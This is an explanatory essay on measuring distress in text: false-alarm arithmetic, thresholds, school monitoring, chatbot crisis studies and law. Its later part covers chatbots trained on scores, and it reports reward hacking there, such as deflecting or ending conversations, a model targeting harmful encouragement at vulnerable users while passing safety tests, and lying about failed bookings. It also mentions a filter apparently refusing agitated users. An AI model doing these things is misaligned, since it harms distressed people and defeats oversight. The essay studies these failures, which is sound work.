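Suppose a woman's writing accurately conveys her distress up to a level of 5. Above that, she fears the consequences of showing it and hides 1.5 points for each additional point she feels. The detector still scores her words at 10 plus 5 points for each point of distress they convey.

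| Felt distress | Distress her words convey | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 35 |
| 7 | 4 | 30 |
| 9 | 3 | 25 |

Suppose a woman's detector score peaks when her distress is at 5 and then falls, so that she scores 25 at both 3 and 9. With noise of 10 points per message, the average of 25 messages will typically be within about 2 points of 25, and the average of 100 within about 1. If the detector treats a score of 25 as distress of 3, more text only makes that wrong estimate more precise when she is at 9. Comparing her with her own baseline also fails. If she is normally at 4, with a score of 30, a week at 9 looks like a slight improvement because her score drops to 25.

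Many people evidently say more as things get worse. In Brausch and colleagues' sample, disclosure was somewhat more common for suicide attempts (84%) than for suicidal thoughts (75%). McHugh and colleagues found that expressed suicide plans were more strongly linked to later suicide than suicidal thoughts in general, although only four studies covered plans. But how much a particular writer discloses depends on what she expects to happen if she is honest. A validation study that averages over everyone could show a respectable slope between scores and distress while including some people whose scores fall as they get worse.

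Text written under different conditions can help measure distress when more text written under the same conditions can't. If the woman who scored 9 trusted one reader enough to hide nothing, a single message to that reader would have an expected score of 55. Even with 10 points of noise, that message would be better evidence of her state than a hundred guarded messages to everyone else.

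## Setting the threshold and counting the errors

A company that knows how its scores relate to distress still has to choose a threshold, the score at which it acts. It might show the user a helpline number, send the conversation to a human reviewer or notify a parent. A lower threshold catches more people in distress but also flags more people who are fine.

Sensitivity is the share of distressed people who set off the alarm. Specificity is the share of non-distressed people who don't set it off. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are set off by distressed people. In the first section's example of 100 messages, the detector's sensitivity and PPV were both 5 out of 10, and its specificity was 85 out of 90, or 94%. Computer scientists call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision".

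### Why most alarms can be false

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector identifies these users with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Among a million users, 1,500 have such a conversation, and the detector catches 1,350 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 users. Only about 12% of its 11,335 alarms are correct.

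The same detector would look superb in a typical test, where researchers often include as many crisis conversations as ordinary ones.

| Share of people with the condition | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.15% | 12% |

Catching every case would raise the PPV only from 12% to 13%, but raising the specificity from 99% to 99.9% would bring it to 57%. For rare conditions, the PPV depends much more on how rarely the detector flags people who are fine than on how many cases it catches.

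An alarm that is right 12% of the time is still informative, because the person who set it off is about 80 times as likely to be at risk as the average user, but the number of alarms is a problem. NPR multiplies OpenAI's estimate by ChatGPT's reported 900 million users and gets over 1.35 million people a week. For 900 million users, the detector in the example would produce about 10 million alarms a week, roughly 9 million of them false. If each reviewer handled 500 alarms a week, reviewing them all would take about 20,000 people.

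OpenAI describes the same problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but gives no figures for precision or recall.

The estimate of 0.15% also depends on those figures. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 0.15% of users. The true share is about 0.11% if its specificity is 99.95%, and about 0.06% if its specificity is 99.9%. That difference of 0.05 percentage points in specificity would be hard to measure, yet it halves the estimated share. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers a great deal.

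The error rate also depends on whether it is counted per message or per user. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand ordinary messages, and a service flags a user if any of her messages is flagged. If she sends 50 ordinary messages a week and the errors are independent, her chance of a false alarm that week is about 5%, so a specificity of 99.9% per message becomes about 95% per user per week.

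The 0.15% figure is based on explicit indicators in text, not felt states. It leaves out someone who is planning suicide but only asks ChatGPT for recipes, and it might include someone who made a grim joke. Since many people with suicidal thoughts tell nobody, the share of users who feel suicidal could be much higher than the share who say so.

### The people an alarm misses

In a hypothetical population with more ordinary distress, 1,000 of 10,000 people are distressed. Of these, 600 say so plainly, 250 hide it because they fear what the reader will think or do, and 150 can't put it into words. These numbers are invented, as is the chance that the alarm sounds for each group.

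| Group | People | Chance of an alarm | Alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed, say so plainly | 600 | 90% | 540 | 60 |
| Distressed, hide it | 250 | 20% | 50 | 200 |
| Distressed, can't word it | 150 | 30% | 45 | 105 |
| Not distressed | 9,000 | 5% | 450 | – |

The detector catches 635 distressed people, misses 365 and raises 450 false alarms. Of the 365 it misses, 305 are among the 400 who hide their distress or can't put it into words. Its sensitivity is 63.5% overall, 90% for people who write plainly and 24% for those 400.

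A company that estimated the number of distressed users by counting alarms would get 1,085, close to the true number of 1,000, because the 450 false alarms roughly offset the 365 misses.

The company could miss this problem in its own test. Suppose it checks the detector against a questionnaire, which the 400 people answer as guardedly as they write. The company would then count 600 distressed people, of whom the detector caught 540, and report a sensitivity of 90%. It would record the 95 correct alarms among the 400 as false. A developer who raised the threshold to remove those alarms would lose the detector's only correct detections among the people who are hardest to find.

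Tests of current chatbots are consistent with the direction of these invented rates but don't measure their size. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on tests by mpathic, a company that AI laboratories pay to improve their models. Its co-founder said many systems do fairly well when the risk is very explicit, but almost all struggled with more nuanced signals. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested three smaller models and found them generally reliable on explicit disclosures, but rated a noticeable share of replies as inappropriate or harmful. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*, the nonprofit Transluce simulated over 50,000 conversations and found that models handle obvious crises much better than they used to, but often still comply when a user asks for fiction or role-play about the user's own death.

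All of these tests use invented conversations in which the author planted a sign of danger for the model to find. The bereaved student's "I'm fine, just tired" gave a model much less to find, so real miss rates for people who hide their distress may be higher than tests with subtle cues suggest.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose that scores within each group follow a bell curve, with the same spread in every group. We can then use the chances in the table to calculate how far apart the groups are, and from that the results at other thresholds.

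| | High threshold | Original threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms (of 9,000) | 90 | 450 | 1,350 |
| Caught, say so plainly (of 600) | 435 | 540 | 582 |
| Caught, hide it or can't word it (of 400) | 33 | 95 | 182 |
| Missed | 532 | 365 | 236 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 84% | 59% | 36% |

Moving from the original threshold to the low one catches 129 more distressed people but adds 900 false alarms, about seven for each extra person caught. Most of the gain, 87 people, comes from those who hide their distress or can't put it into words, but the low threshold still misses more than half of all such people. Catching half of the people who hide their distress would mean flagging about 21% of people who aren't distressed.

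The right threshold depends on what the alarm leads to. Let H be the harm of acting on a false alarm and B the benefit of acting on a true one. If p is the chance that the person is distressed, acting does more good than harm when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means that

p > H / (H + B)

If showing a helpline number does 1 unit of harm to someone who doesn't need it and 50 units of good to someone who does, it is worthwhile whenever p is above about 2%. If sending police to someone's door does 50 units of harm when the alarm is false and 100 units of good when it is true, it is worthwhile only when p is above about 33%. With a PPV of 12%, the average alarm justifies showing the number but not sending the police. A service can therefore use several thresholds, with gentler responses at the lower ones.

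These values are guesses, and people will disagree about them. A false alarm can also do more harm than it seems to, because users tend to write more guardedly once they learn that their words may bring a stranger to their door.

Another option is to check each alarm a second time. Suppose a second program reviews the 11,335 alarms from the ChatGPT example and keeps 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 1,215 true alarms and 499 false ones, so 71% of the remaining alarms are true, while sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%. This works only if the second program makes different mistakes from the first. If both process the same sentence, they may well misclassify the same joke, and neither can detect what the writer left out.

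### Chatbots in use

OpenAI has published more about its handling of crises than most companies, but most of its figures concern ChatGPT's replies. In automated tests on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, it rated 91% of the October 2025 model's replies as compliant with its guidelines, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so it cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

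In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI also acknowledged that it had sometimes failed to block content because its classifier underestimated how severe the content was. It said it was adjusting its thresholds but didn't say how many more false alarms this would cause.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update for risks that emerge gradually. In tests with long conversations about suicide and self-harm, "safe-response performance" improved by 50%, but without the starting level we can't tell whether that means a rise from, say, 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the safety notes that ChatGPT now carries over from earlier chats. This is useful evidence that the notes do little damage to everyday conversation, but it doesn't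 measure how often the system raises a false alarm.

In October 2026 TIME reported on a study of how chatbots handle a crisis once they have noticed it. The article, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), said the chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. The study, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), is by Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies data for training them. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 conversations in which a user discloses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For each conversation, the clinicians settled on a list of things a good reply should do. A panel of three language models then judged whether the replies of 25 chatbots did them.

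The median chatbot met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis and 70.3% of those for pointing the user to help. In 35.3% of the conversations where a chatbot met every recognition criterion, its reply left out at least one referral or safety step the clinicians had asked for.

The press made this sound worse than it is. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* relayed TIME's report as saying that chatbots offered no useful resources in about 35% of the dialogues. When Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with something missing, 94.5% included some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The usual fault was incomplete or generic guidance, such as leaving out the service that suited the situation.

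The clinicians' lists are also open to dispute. When Rein and colleagues asked the chatbots to compare their own replies, which had missed a criterion, with ones that met it, the chatbots often produced arguments for leaving it out. Those arguments may be wrong, but some clinicians might accept them in some cases. Clinicians agreed least on recognition, at 75.1%, because they differed over whether a reply has to name the distress or can show understanding without naming it.

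The study can't produce a false alarm rate, because all 718 conversations are crises. A chatbot that also gave a crisis line to every user who wasn't in crisis would score no worse on this test. One chatbot's service returned no reply in 7.5% of the conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. This happened in 34.2% of the conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A filter that reacted to heated language instead of danger would produce this pattern.

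Giving someone a crisis line's number also doesn't ensure that they will call or get help. NPR says it is unclear whether Sophie Rottenberg contacted the 988 crisis line that ChatGPT recommended. A representative of the nonprofit Crisis Text Line told TIME that people have reached the service after hearing about it from a chatbot, but that nobody yet knows how well such referrals work.

### An audit of real conversations

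*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting the cases a system misses in everyday use. It studied Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs four of the six researchers. A separate classifier looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and shows a banner with crisis resources when it finds them.

The researchers sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had consented, and used a language model to search them for the same signs. It flagged 800, and the classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinical psychologists reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. If all 456 were genuine, the classifier caught about 85% of the known cases. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed. The other three were about self-harm, not suicide.

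Using two systems that work differently helped. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. Messages that used only the code didn't trigger the classifier, but the chatbot interpreted them and offered help.

The study's headline failure rate is three in 20,000 conversations, or 0.015%. Most of those conversations contained nothing to miss, so even a system that never helped anyone would have failed in only about 2.7% of the 20,000, judging by the known cases. Sensitivity avoids this problem because it divides by the number of people at risk.

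No one reviewed the 19,200 conversations that the language model didn't flag, so the reported failure rate is a lower bound, as Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge. The psychologists could have read a random sample of them to narrow the uncertainty. If they had found no missed risk in 300 conversations, the rate of missed risk among the unflagged conversations would probably be below 1%, which still allows for up to 192 missed conversations. A sample of about 3,000 with no missed risk would lower that limit to 19. Even then, the psychologists could identify only the risk that users had expressed.

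The study also shows the effect of changing a threshold. In the first 10,000 conversations, the psychologists reviewed any conversation the classifier had not flagged if the language model flagged it in at least one of four runs. They confirmed a risk in 45 of 276, or 16%. For the second 10,000, the researchers required three runs out of four, and the psychologists confirmed 35 of 68, or 51%. The stricter rule cut the number of conversations to review by three quarters. It probably also missed some genuine cases, but the two batches came from different months, so the drop from 45 to 35 doesn't show how many.

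The researchers didn't measure false alarms by the classifier, and they recommend that future studies do so.

### School monitoring

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students type on school accounts and devices. Lurye (2025) says in the Associated Press report *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that companies keep their false alert rates private, so the public learns them only if a school keeps its own records.

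Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds to be non-issues. More than 200 were false alarms from homework. One student said that Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

A PPV of roughly a third would be quite good for something as rare as a suicidal crisis. But the alerts also covered other things, including nudity and threats, and the officials judged the incidents by how they looked to them. The figures also leave out distressed students who set off no alert. School officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. That may well be true, and it could justify many false alarms, depending on the consequences of those alarms.

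Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use* reports that Gaggle sent nearly 190 alerts in its first weeks, many outside school hours. Staff were overwhelmed, which the superintendent blamed on a lack of training. Tired staff may start to dismiss alerts, which would lower the sensitivity of the whole system even if the software stayed the same.

Alerts can also harm students. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. This doesn't mean that 72 alerts were right, because state law lets the authorities require an examination when they believe someone may be dangerous to themselves or others. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember such an examination as traumatic. By the rule above, an alert that can lead to an involuntary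 examination needs a much higher chance of being right than one that leads to a quiet talk with a counsellor.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, and some others. Operators must have a protocol for referring users to a crisis service when they express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. A user injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

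The duty depends on what the user expresses. In the example with 10,000 people, an operator could comply fully and still miss most of the 400 who hide their distress or can't put it into words. A legislature probably can't demand more, since no company can be required to read what a user didn't write. The right to sue gives operators a reason to set a low threshold, because the law penalises a missing referral but not an unnecessary one. That bias is reasonable as long as the response is only a notice with a phone number.

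From July 2027 operators must report each year how many referral notices they issued. A rise could mean that more users are distressed, that the detector improved, or that the operator lowered its threshold, and two companies with the same count could have very different shares of true alarms. The law doesn't require them to report false alarms or misses. It does require them to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but doesn't define these. According to an analysis by a California Assembly committee, an earlier draft would also have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up and to undergo regular outside audits. Those audits might have checked the detectors themselves.

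The European Union's AI Act treats emotion recognition much more strictly, but does not cover emotion recognition from text. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as face, voice or movements. The Act bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and classes other emotion recognition systems as high-risk.

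The wording of the ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit it to such data, to keep it consistent with the definition. In their examples, the ban doesn't cover a program that infers emotions from written text to determine an article's tone, but does cover one that infers emotions from the way a person types. By this reasoning, the ban would apply to an employer that inferred workers' anxiety from their typing rhythm, but not to one that scored the same anxiety in their emails. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could interpret the ban more broadly.

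The Act justifies its caution on the grounds that emotional expression varies across cultures, across situations, and even within one person, and that these systems have limited reliability. These are good reasons to be careful with text as well as with faces and voices. Rai and colleagues' models used only written posts, and they predicted depression much better for White Americans than for Black Americans.

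## What an optimizer does when the score is its target

A detector scores what people write, and a company may act on the result. The company could also train its chatbot to lower users' distress scores. The chatbot would then be an optimizer, a system that its developers adjust to raise or lower a score. Its replies affect what people write next, so the score can fall without anyone feeling better.

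Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train a chatbot to score well. The chatbot produces several replies to the same message, a program scores them, and the training software makes replies like the highest-scoring ones more likely. This repeats many thousands of times. The adjustment depends only on the score, so a chatbot can learn to discourage people from talking about their distress even if no developer wanted that.

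### Five routes to a lower score

Suppose the bereaved student writes to a chatbot instead of her friend, and this time she is frank: "My dad's funeral was today and I can't stop crying." Several kinds of reply would lower the distress scores of her later messages.

| Route | What the chatbot might do | Her felt distress |
|---|---|---|
| Relieve the distress | Help her get through the evening and encourage her to call her sister | Falls |
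| Discourage its expression | Answer every mention of crying with the same paragraph about professional help | Stays the same or rises |
| Change the subject or close the conversation | Ask about her holiday plans, or wish her good night | Probably stays the same |
| Lose distressed users | Be so unhelpful when she is sad that she stops using it | Stays the same, out of the company's sight |
| Elicit words the detector misreads | Ask her to end each message with something she is grateful for | May not change |

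In the equation from the first section, S = a + bD + cX + e, only the first route works by lowering D, her felt distress. Discouraging her from expressing distress lowers b, because her words reveal less of any distress she feels. A new subject or a gratitude list changes cX, the part of the score that comes from everything else in the text. If she stops writing, she gets no score.

The other four routes aren't always bad for her. Someone who has talked about a death for two hours may be glad of a change of subject, and listing things she is grateful for might cheer her up a little. Advice to see a professional is often right. But the score would reward these replies just as much if they only made her give up.

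### Why the cheapest route tends to win

Suppose there is a 0.90 chance that the detector flags a message like her first one. Ten turns of good help would cut that chance to 0.05. One turn of deflection, such as "That sounds hard. Get some rest, and good night!", would cut it to 0.20, mainly because it leaves her little to say except "thanks, night". Deflection therefore lowers the chance about eight times as much per turn as help does (0.70 versus an average of 0.085).

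Help still ends with the lower score. An optimizer that counted only the final message, with no limit on turns, would favour help. But each turn takes computing time, and help's nine extra turns gain only 0.15. The optimizer would favour deflection if the penalty for each turn were more than about 1.7% of the penalty for a flag.

Many companies would also count every flagged message, and a user who is getting good help keeps writing about her father. If the chance of a flag falls steadily over the ten turns, her ten messages produce about 4.3 flags on average. After the deflection, she might send one message, which would produce 0.2 flags on average. Even ten messages at that rate would produce only 2.

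Trial and error also finds short ways to improve the score sooner than long ones. If an untrained chatbot makes a good move half the time, it will make ten in a row in about one conversation in 1,000, whereas one-line deflections turn up constantly. This comparison overstates the difficulty of learning to help, because partial help earns partial credit in this example. But people often say worse things once they feel safe, so the first few turns of good help could raise the distress score.

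All these probabilities are invented, and a better detector would change them. Suppose it took the whole conversation into account, so that a quick "good night" lowered the chance of a flag only from 0.90 to 0.85. Deflection would then gain 0.05 per turn, less than help does.

### What the company would see

In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the alarm caught 635 of the 1,000 who were distressed, including 540 of the 600 who said so plainly. Suppose 300 of those 600 learn from months of deflecting replies to hide their distress. Their chance of setting off the alarm drops from 90% to 20%, so it catches 60 of them instead of 270. The total caught falls from 635 to 425, even though 1,000 people are still distressed.

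The table compares this with what would happen if the chatbot helped the same 300 people until they were no longer distressed, or if they left.

| What happens to the 300 | People still distressed | Distressed people caught | All alarms | Alarms per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 635 | 1,085 | 10.9 |
| The chatbot helps them | 700 | 365 | 830 | 8.3 |
| They learn to hide it | 1,000 | 425 | 875 | 8.8 |
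| They leave | 1,000, of whom 300 are elsewhere | 365 | 815 | 8.4 |

The alarm rate falls by roughly a fifth in each of the last three cases, so a company that looked only at this rate could announce the same success in all three. Teaching 300 people to hide their distress lowers the number of alarms as much as relieving 247 people would. The company would need evidence other than the score to tell the cases apart.

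### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart originally remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways this can happen. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which draws on their work, lists four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

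Regressional failure happens whenever the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. Suppose a developer keeps the best-scoring of every four replies. The kept reply will score about one standard deviation above average. If the score correlates at 0.3 with how much a reply relieves the user's distress, the kept reply will be only about 0.3 standard deviations better than average at relieving it.

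Extremal failure happens when optimization pushes a system beyond the conditions in which the score correlated with distress. A company might validate its detector on ordinary conversations, then train the chatbot until half of its users' messages are two-word thanks. The company would not have tested whether a low score still indicates little distress in those conversations.

Causal failure happens when an optimizer changes something that correlates with the goal without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. Changing the subject and eliciting cheerful words are causal failures too, like the first section's example of steering users away from the topic of health.

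*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes adversarial failure as the trained system manipulating the proxy. The language models in that study were too weak to do this, though the paper warned that later ones might not be. An example would be a chatbot that learned which users it could easily silence and treated them differently. Losing distressed users doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds of failure, because the score can stay accurate for everyone who remains while the average falls because distressed users have left.

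El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that which form occurs depends on how the gaps between measure and goal are distributed. Rare but very large gaps make harm more likely. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 greatly lowers the distress score while making the user feel worse. A developer who picks the best-scoring of four replies will see such a reply about 0.4% of the time, but one who picks from 10,000 will almost always find one and choose it.

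### Training a chatbot to get heart reactions

Meta has tried this kind of training on real users, with a different score. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to get more of the heart reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. They mention the sentiment of the user's next message as another signal that developers could use in the same way.

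Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart. The researchers first trained a program on a million replies to predict which ones would. Across ten versions of the chatbot not trained directly for hearts, the program's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts users gave.

They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version. Real users sent each version at least a million prompts.

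| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The trained versions therefore ended conversations more often, and both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the untrained version. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye.

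In one published example, a user says the day is going badly. The ordinary reply expresses sympathy and ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply with the higher predicted score also begins with sympathy, but instead of asking that question, it says tough times are temporary and offers a list of resources. Han and colleagues explain that leaving out the follow-up question and offering resources makes a heart more likely. This is the third route, closing the conversation, and it appeared even though no distress score was involved.

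The 28% rise in hearts amounted to only 280 more per million replies. Replies containing "bye" rose by about 20,800 per million, or roughly 74 more for each extra heart.

The prediction program worked, in that chatbots with higher predicted scores did get more hearts. The problem was that hearts did not reliably indicate a good conversation. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. That was true when nobody had trained the chatbot to collect hearts, but it may not be true of hearts given for a cheerful goodbye. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a user's feelings probably matter most.

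### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when some users reward replies that harm them. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation such as drugs, violence or theft. Those who wanted encouragement gave high ratings to replies that offered it, and within a few rounds of training the chatbot was encouraging them.

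The researchers then made only 2% of the users vulnerable in this way. Background notes suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and described everyone else as independent. The trained chatbot gave harmful encouragement to the 2% and sensible advice to the rest. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When the researchers had a similarly trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always presented the harmful reply as good for the user.

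A sentiment score would probably have rewarded the same replies, since people tend to sound pleased when they get the permission they wanted. Optimizing for a low distress score might mostly affect different people, those who go quiet most easily. Someone who apologises for bothering the chatbot may stop mentioning how she feels after one cool reply, whereas a more insistent user would complain.

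The experiment shows that training can find users who give this kind of feedback even when they are few. It can't show how many real people give it, because the researchers programmed the simulated users to do so. Williams and colleagues say that a test with real users would be expensive and ethically difficult.

They also trained over conversations of up to ten steps to test whether longer planning would produce more manipulation. Training became so unstable that the harm was no greater than with one or two steps. The same instability would make it hard to train a chatbot to give good help over ten turns.

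### Training on a simulated user's mood

Two projects came closer to using a distress score as the target. Both replaced the user with a language model, which let the developers score the simulated user's mood.

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to simulate people with personal troubles, each with a personality, a background and a hidden aim. The simulated user's emotion score, from 0 to 100, changed after every reply, and the final score was the reward. Training on this reward raised the average score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%.

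After training, the model praised and empathised far more than before, and it rarely gave advice. That might suit a grieving student. But in 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the simulated user's aim was to hear that she was not at fault, and agreeing with her raises the score even if she was.

DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in the final test, so the 79.2 mainly shows that the model had learned to satisfy users as DeepSeek-V3 simulates them. Wang and colleagues call the scores "verifiable" because each change follows from reasoning steps that a developer can read, but reading those steps can't confirm that a real person would feel the same. They cite evidence that the emotion score agrees well with a psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy, but that evidence comes from using the score to evaluate models, before anyone trained a model to raise it.

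The best model's score dropped from 79.2 to 59.6 with a second set of simulated users, who were harder to please and more reserved about their feelings. Training on these users from the start produced an even lower score with them, 44.7, perhaps because they gave the model too little feedback to learn from. If real people are similar, a chatbot will learn least about comforting people who hide their distress.

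Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained a system that looks up information and makes bookings for users. After each reply, a simulated user produced an emotion scored as +1, 0 or −1.

| Reward in training | Simulated user's sentiment | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.327 | 54.4% |
| Sentiment only | 0.404 | 49.0% |
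| Task completion only | 0.339 | 56.9% |
| Both | 0.352 | 58.0% |

When sentiment was the only reward, the system's simulated users were the most contented, but it did the worst job for them. It also got wrong or left out more details. Feng and colleagues suggest that a reply can please the simulated user even if its information is invented or incomplete. When they repeated the experiment with another model, Phi-3.5-mini, however, the sentiment reward raised task completion from 47.2% to 49.8%.

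### What developers do about it

The simplest remedy is to give the score less weight, as Han and colleagues recommend. The version with a weight of 0.1 did not repeat its goodbyes as the other one did. But it got only about a third as many extra hearts as the other version, while its use of "bye" increased about 60% as much, and it too asked half as many follow-up questions. A moderate weight evidently limits the damage, but by less than the lack of repeated goodbyes suggests.

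Another remedy is to reward several things at once. Feng and colleagues' system did best with both rewards. It helps that a program can check whether a booking went through, but there is no such check for comfort. Meta's helpfulness score came from expert annotators' preferences, so for emotional conversations it has the same weakness as other reader labels. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter version for future work, in which a heart would count only if the reply also scored well on helpfulness.

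Wang and colleagues argue that simulated emotion scores themselves help protect against gaming, because developers can trace how each score came about and a wide range of simulated users makes it harder to succeed with one trick. As evidence, they note that their models did not raise their scores just by writing longer replies. That rules out one shortcut but not others. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) rewarded a companion chatbot for sounding human. When they trained the reward program on replies without the preceding conversation, the results sounded human but didn't make sense in context, so they added the context.

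Developers can also try to remove bad behaviour during training. Williams and colleagues mixed in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, and the model did better on safety tests, but its harmful behaviour hardly decreased. They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training, which often helped. But in a setting where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed bookings, the filter stopped the lies and the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Similarly, a company that penalised "bye" might get a chatbot that changes the subject.

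A newer method updates the penalties during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used only a program that predicts which replies people prefer, its score kept rising while results on outside tests eventually got worse. They had a language model periodically read the training conversations and write penalties for bad habits that the score seemed to favour. This allowed longer training and improved results on the outside tests. It is the most encouraging result for anything like emotional support. But the penalties can only target habits that show up in the conversations, which don't include users who have stopped writing.

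*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over several time periods, instead of one reaction. Developers can then see which behaviour is pushing the reward up and penalise it if necessary. With Meta's chatbot, for example, they might find more hearts today and fewer conversations next week. But these are still behaviours, and people return to a chatbot for many reasons besides feeling better.

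### Whether anyone asked the users

Han and colleagues counted hearts and did not ask people how they felt, and the users in Williams's and Wang's experiments were programs. Feng and colleagues, however, had paid participants complete an assigned task with one of three systems, then rate their own sentiment from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.22 for the system trained on both rewards, 4.05 for a version without the emotional training, and 3.86 for an older system.

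Only the difference from the older system was statistically significant. With about 100 ratings for each of the two newer versions, a gap of 0.17 or more would arise by chance nearly one time in five if the ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9. The researchers didn't test the sentiment-only version on people, so nobody knows whether its high simulated sentiment would have carried over to them.

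In the participants' conversations, warm goodbyes rose from 10.2% to 22.2%, but unlike in Meta's, clarifying questions also rose, from 53.1% to 72.7%. Perhaps the reward for completing the task favoured asking, since a booking fails if a detail is missing. Someone's mood after a booking is very different from grief.

Other recent studies have asked chatbot users about their feelings without training the chatbot on a score, and the results are mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a randomized trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships with other people. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did, and several others in which people who used AI companions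 were lonelier on average.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI twice, asking about negative feelings and loneliness. Sustained use predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other people. The study wasn't a trial, so people whose lives were getting worse may also have been more likely to keep using the app. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on chatbots and mental health as limited by small samples and a lack of long-term studies.

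No published trial seems to have assigned people to a chatbot trained to improve a distress or sentiment score. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) mentions the closest design, a 2026 trial in which researchers assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is one likely result of training on approval.

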